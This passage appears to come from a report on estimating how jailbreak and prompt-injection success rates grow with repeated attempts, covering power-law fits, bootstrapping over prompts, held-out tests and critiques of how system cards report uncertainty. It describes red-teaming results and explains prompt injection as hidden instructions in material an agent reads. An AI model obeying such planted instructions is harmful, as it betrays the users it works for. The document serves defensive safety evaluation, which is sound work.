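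Panfilov and colleagues used this line to forecast how often human attackers will succeed against future models, treating a person as an attacker with a score of 89.8%. The line gives a success rate of 64% against a model that scores 80%, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 2% against one that scores 98%. They conclude that human attackers will become less effective as models improve.

The direction is plausible, but the estimates are sensitive to small changes in score because log odds change rapidly near the top of the test. The drop from 11% to 2% depends on three questions in every hundred, and a few errors in the answer key could have as large an effect. Raising the assumed human score from 89.8% to 93% nearly doubles the forecast against the 95% model, from 11% to 20%.

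The 600 pairs also contain less information than 600 independent pairs would, because they share 22 attackers and 29 targets. Four early Llama models resisted attack much better than expected from their scores, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median line. They attribute this resistance to heavier safety training, which the capability gap doesn't measure. Models from a developer that trains for safety more or less heavily than its competitors could therefore fall on either side of the line.

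A test on new models compared the curves for several model families with results on leading closed models, all of which scored higher than every attacker. The Qwen2.5 curve predicted these results best, but choosing the best of several curves after seeing the results makes the agreement look stronger than it would for a curve chosen in advance. At gaps below −3.5, the measured success rates stayed under 20%, while the median line predicts about 0.1%. With 50 requests, a single success counts as 2%, so the experiment couldn't have confirmed a rate that low.

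The forecast also holds the attacker fixed. Attackers can use AI models too, and Panfilov and colleagues warn that more capable open models will put existing systems at greater risk. If the attackers' models improve as fast as the targets in log odds, the gap between them and the predicted success rate both stay constant. The forecast is also limited to 25 attempts, and success at 25 attempts is a poor guide to success at 10,000 without a separate fit to the attempts curve.

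## Reporting a fit and its uncertainty

Suppose a developer makes 100 attempts on each of 100 harmful prompts, and 30 prompts survive. A power law fitted from the 20th attempt onwards has an exponent of 0.40, with a standard error of 0.08. The developer wants to know how many prompts would survive 10,000 attempts. The power law gives

30% × (10,000/100)^(−0.40) = 4.8%.

This forecast could be wrong for four reasons. Chance affects which attempts succeed and which prompts end up in the test. The survival curve may stop following a power law. The attack, the model or the judge may change after the test. The error bars that Hughes and colleagues published account only for chance in which attempts succeed.

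Official guidance is little help with forecasts like this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for outside evaluators and does not cover adversarial testing or the interpretation of results. Developers therefore have to adapt advice meant for ordinary benchmarks.

### How the error grows with distance

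If S(n) is the survival rate after n attempts, a power law with exponent b predicts

ln S(N) = ln S(n) − b ln(N/n).

The last term multiplies any error in b by ln(N/n). If S(n) is exact, then

standard error of ln S(N) = standard error of b × ln(N/n).

In the example this is 0.08 × ln 100, or 0.37. Two standard errors are 0.74, and e^0.74 is about 2.1, so dividing and multiplying 4.8% by 2.1 gives a 95% range of 2.3% to 9.9%. Exponents of 0.56 and 0.24 give the same limits. Each further tenfold increase in attempts multiplies this factor of 2.1 by about 1.45.

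Feng and colleagues calculate the interval for their anchored forecast this way, treating the measured 30% as exact. But with 100 prompts, that measurement has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, or 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. If the two errors were unrelated, the combined standard error would be √(0.37² + 0.15²) = 0.40, and the range would be 2.1% to 10.6%.

The errors are usually related, however. A sample with too many hard prompts tends to have too high a survival rate and too low an exponent, both of which raise the forecast. If the errors reinforced each other completely, the range would be 1.7% to 13.5%.

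### Why the prompts must be resampled

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into two parts. With M questions and K answers to each,

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / M.

More answers per question reduce only the second part. For an attack, a full run of 100 attempts on one prompt counts as a single answer. With 100 prompts drawn from the Beta(0.4, 4) set, the survival rate at 100 attempts has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. Chance in the attempts alone would give 2.5 points, and chance in the choice of prompts alone would give 3.6. Running the test ten times on the same prompts would reduce the standard error only to 3.7 points. Doubling the number of prompts instead would reduce it to 3.1 points with a fifth as many attempts.

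Resampling only the attempts gives intervals that are too narrow. The problem is worse for extrapolation, because the prompts with no successes in 100 attempts are the ones that matter most at 10,000 attempts. Such a prompt has no successes in any resample of its 100 attempts, so the bootstrap treats its success rate as exactly zero.

The remedy is to draw 100 prompts at random with replacement, keep every recorded attempt on each one, refit the curve and record the forecast. After a few thousand repeats, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the forecasts give a 95% range. The attempts don't need to be resampled as well, because each prompt's record already includes the chance variation in its attempts. This procedure, called the bootstrap, also accounts for the link between the survival rate and the exponent. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but a forecast from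 a fitted curve is more complicated than an average.

If some prompts are rewordings of the same request, the developer should draw whole groups of related prompts. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates standard errors this way for ordinary evaluation scores.

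Even the right bootstrap is unreliable when there are few prompts. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals of plus or minus two standard errors, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100% and still has width when every attempt fails. They found that a simple Bayesian interval worked equally well. Neither formula applies directly to an extrapolated rate, so with few prompts a bootstrap range for a forecast is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

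Resampling prompts makes sense only if the developer cares about prompts outside the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, the US standards agency's summary of this work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Attackers can write their own requests, so the wider population is nearly always the relevant one for safety.

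### Adding a second curve

The bootstrap can't show that the power law is the wrong curve, because every refit uses a power law. The simplest check is to repeat the forecast with another curve that fits the data about equally well. The table compares the power law with the curve produced by a lognormal spread of difficulty, which has the same survival rate and slope at 100 attempts.

| Attempts | Power law | Its range from the exponent | Lognormal |
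|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% | 8.3% to 17% | 9.3% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 2.3% to 9.9% | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 1.9% | 0.6% to 5.7% | 0.2% |

The choice of curve matters less than the error in the exponent at 1,000 attempts, but more at 10,000. Suppose a fit is extrapolated from n attempts to N. If the true exponent rises steadily with the logarithm of N, the error from assuming a straight line grows roughly as the square of ln(N/n), while the error from uncertainty in the exponent grows in proportion to ln(N/n). The two curves differ by a factor of 1.3 after one tenfold increase in attempts and 2.9 after two.

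The lognormal has a separate range, from 6.9% survival at 10,000 attempts if its slope at 100 attempts is 0.24 to 0.2% if the slope is 0.56. The developer could report that the power law predicts 4.8% and the lognormal 1.7%, with a combined range of 0.2% to 9.9% before allowing for the error in the 30%. This is much less impressive than reporting 4.8% alone, but it more fairly reflects the evidence from 100 attempts per prompt. A third curve might still fall outside the range.

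### Held-out tests

A developer can test a curve's extrapolation on existing data by fitting the curve to the first ten attempts on each prompt, forecasting the survival rate at 100 attempts, and comparing the forecast with the recorded rate.

Published prompt injection figures for Claude Opus 4.5 allow a rough version of this test. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. Each curve in the next table passes exactly through the first two rates.

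| Curve | Forecast success at 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Power law in the survival rate | 54% |
| Power law in −log(ASR) | 68% |
| Beta distribution | 85% |
| Measured | 63% |

The forecasts differ by 31 percentage points after a tenfold extrapolation, and the first two rates give no reason to prefer any of them. The form that Hughes and colleagues use comes closest here. But this is one model, and a proper test would fit the counts for every prompt instead of two averages.

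Passing such a test supports an extrapolation of about the same length. A forecast from 100 attempts to 10,000 covers two tenfold increases, so a matching test would require fitting to the first attempt and predicting the hundredth, which won't work. The alternative is to make many more attempts on a random subset of the prompts and check the forecast there.

Held-out attempts on the same prompts also don't test how well the forecast applies to other prompts. Feng and colleagues examined this by fitting their model to only some of their 159 requests and forecasting the success rate for all of them. The average error rose from 1.7 percentage points with the full set to 2.1 with 80 requests and 2.9 with 40. These figures somewhat understate the error on new requests, because the full set includes the requests used in the fit. Fitting half the prompts and forecasting the other half would be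 a stricter test.

A forecast of a new test's result needs a prediction interval, because the result varies by chance even when the forecast survival rate is exactly right. If the true rate is 4.8%, a fresh set of 100 prompts will usually have between one and nine survivors.

### One-sided bounds and weights

A developer deciding whether a safeguard is strong enough mainly needs to know how low survival could be. A one-sided 95% bound shifts the estimate by 1.645 standard errors in the direction that lowers survival. For the power law in the example, this gives an exponent of 0.53 and a lower bound of 2.6% on survival, or a success rate of 97.4%.

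The developer can use the same bound to limit attempts, for example by blocking an attacker before survival falls below 10%. Survival falls to 10% after about 1,560 attempts if the exponent is 0.40, but after about 790 if it is 0.53. The lower figure is the safer limit, although it still assumes a power law.

One way to combine several curves is to give each a weight, draw bootstrap forecasts from each in proportion to its weight, and take the 5th percentile of the mixture. Averaging the central forecasts is less useful because, with equal weights, 4.8% and 1.7% average to 3.2%, which neither curve predicts.

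The bound can depend heavily on the weights:

| Weight on the lognormal | One-sided 95% bound on survival at 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 0.3% |

Researchers often weight each curve by how well it fits the recorded data, but two curves that match closely up to 100 attempts will get similar weights even if they differ greatly at 10,000. Errors in held-out tests are a better basis for the weights, if the tests cover enough attempts to separate the curves. Without good evidence for the weights, the cautious choice is to use the lowest bound from any plausible curve.

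### What system cards report

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's recent cards give success rates at several numbers of attempts, which is an improvement on a single rate, but they report uncertainty less consistently.

In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken at least once. In one prompt injection test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended thinking on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded and 13 scenarios broke. If every scenario had been equally hard, about 27 would have broken, so the success rate alone would have been a poor guide to the effect of repeated attacks.

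A similar test covered 14 scenarios in which the model controlled a computer. Of 2,800 attempts, 15 (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The standard error is 0.14 percentage points if the attempts are treated as independent, and 0.54 points, about four times as large, if the scenarios are treated as the independent units. For the share of scenarios broken, one in 14, the Wilson interval runs from 1% to 31%, while the usual formula gives −6% to 21%, which includes impossible negative values.

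Anthropic highlights the best score in each of these tables and notes that the highlighting doesn't account for the margin of error. It does dismiss one difference as noise, because it came from a single extra success in 2,800 attempts.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives error ranges for some other tests. On 300 harmless questions about elections, it lists a refusal rate of 0.17% ± 0.33% for Opus 5, a range that extends below zero. For Mythos 5.1 it lists 0% with no range, although a true rate of about 1% could also produce no refusals in 300 prompts. Bowyer and colleagues describe both faults in intervals based on the central limit theorem.

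Success rates at high numbers of attempts can also rest on very few scenarios. VentureBeat reported from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that prompt injection against a model controlling a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two rates match 11/14 and 8/14, and the later Opus 5 test used 14 scenarios. If the rates do come from those counts, their 95% Wilson intervals are 52% to 92% and 33% to 79%.

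### Changes after the test

None of these intervals accounts for a change in test conditions, which can shift the result substantially. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on a prompt injection benchmark built by the security company Gray Swan. In September, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. The benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and Anthropic had begun running it with classifiers that could hand some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A precise interval around the July figure would have been little guide to the September result, because it would have described only the July attacks and set-up.

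Better attacks are the most obvious change to expect. By the rule of three, 6,000 independent failures put an upper bound of about 0.05% on the success rate of the attack tested. But Willison (2026), discussing 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts, notes that such failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would also fail.

A developer can't estimate this error by resampling old data. Running the forecast separately for several attacks, judges and kinds of prompt gives some idea of how large the error is, and a new attack is a reason to do this again.

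### When not to extrapolate

Sometimes the same data fit very different forecasts. On the September benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time within one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. If we use only the 15-attempt figure and assume that attempts are independent, the success rate at 1,000 attempts would be 49% if every scenario is equally hard, but would stay near 1% if all the successes came from a few easy scenarios and the rest are unbreakable. Fitting a curve could not narrow that range much without further assumptions, so the figure to report is the measured rate at 15 attempts.

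The number of prompts that broke gives a quick check on whether a power-law forecast is worth making. If d prompts broke over the fitted range, the standard error of the exponent b is roughly b/√d. For an exponent of 0.40, keeping the 95% range within a factor of two in either direction requires about 28 broken prompts for a hundredfold forecast and about 64 for a thousandfold forecast. These are minimums, because they assume that the prompts are independent and that the power law is right.

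A developer should also decline to extrapolate if the local exponent is still changing at the last reliable point, if one or two prompts determine the tail, or if the curve fails its held-out test. The same applies if the uncertainty range is so wide that its two ends lead to different decisions. In that case, more prompts or more attempts help more than a better fit.

### A reporting checklist

- Name the model, attack, judge, prompt set and number of attempts per prompt. The exponent belongs to that combination and may change if any part of it does.
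- Publish the number of attempts and successes for each prompt. Other researchers can then fit a different curve, which they can't do reliably from averages at two or three values of N.
- State the quantity fitted, the fitting method and the range of N. An exponent for the survival rate is not comparable with one for −log(ASR).
- Have people check flagged responses on the hardest prompts. A few false successes there can change the whole tail.
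- Calculate intervals by resampling prompts, or groups of related prompts. Resampling attempts alone leaves out much of the error.
- Show at least two curves, chosen before seeing the forecasts. Otherwise it is easy to pick the curve with the most convenient answer.
- Report a held-out test and its length, even if the curve failed. A close fit to the recorded data is weak evidence about the next tenfold increase.
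- Give the survival rate beside the success rate. A rise in success from 98% to 99% looks small but halves the number of prompts that survive.
- For a safety decision, give a one-sided bound and a threshold set in advance. A central forecast is too optimistic about half the time, even when the curve is right.
- List the changes that would make the forecast out of date. A new attack or a new safeguard can matter more than all the sampling error.
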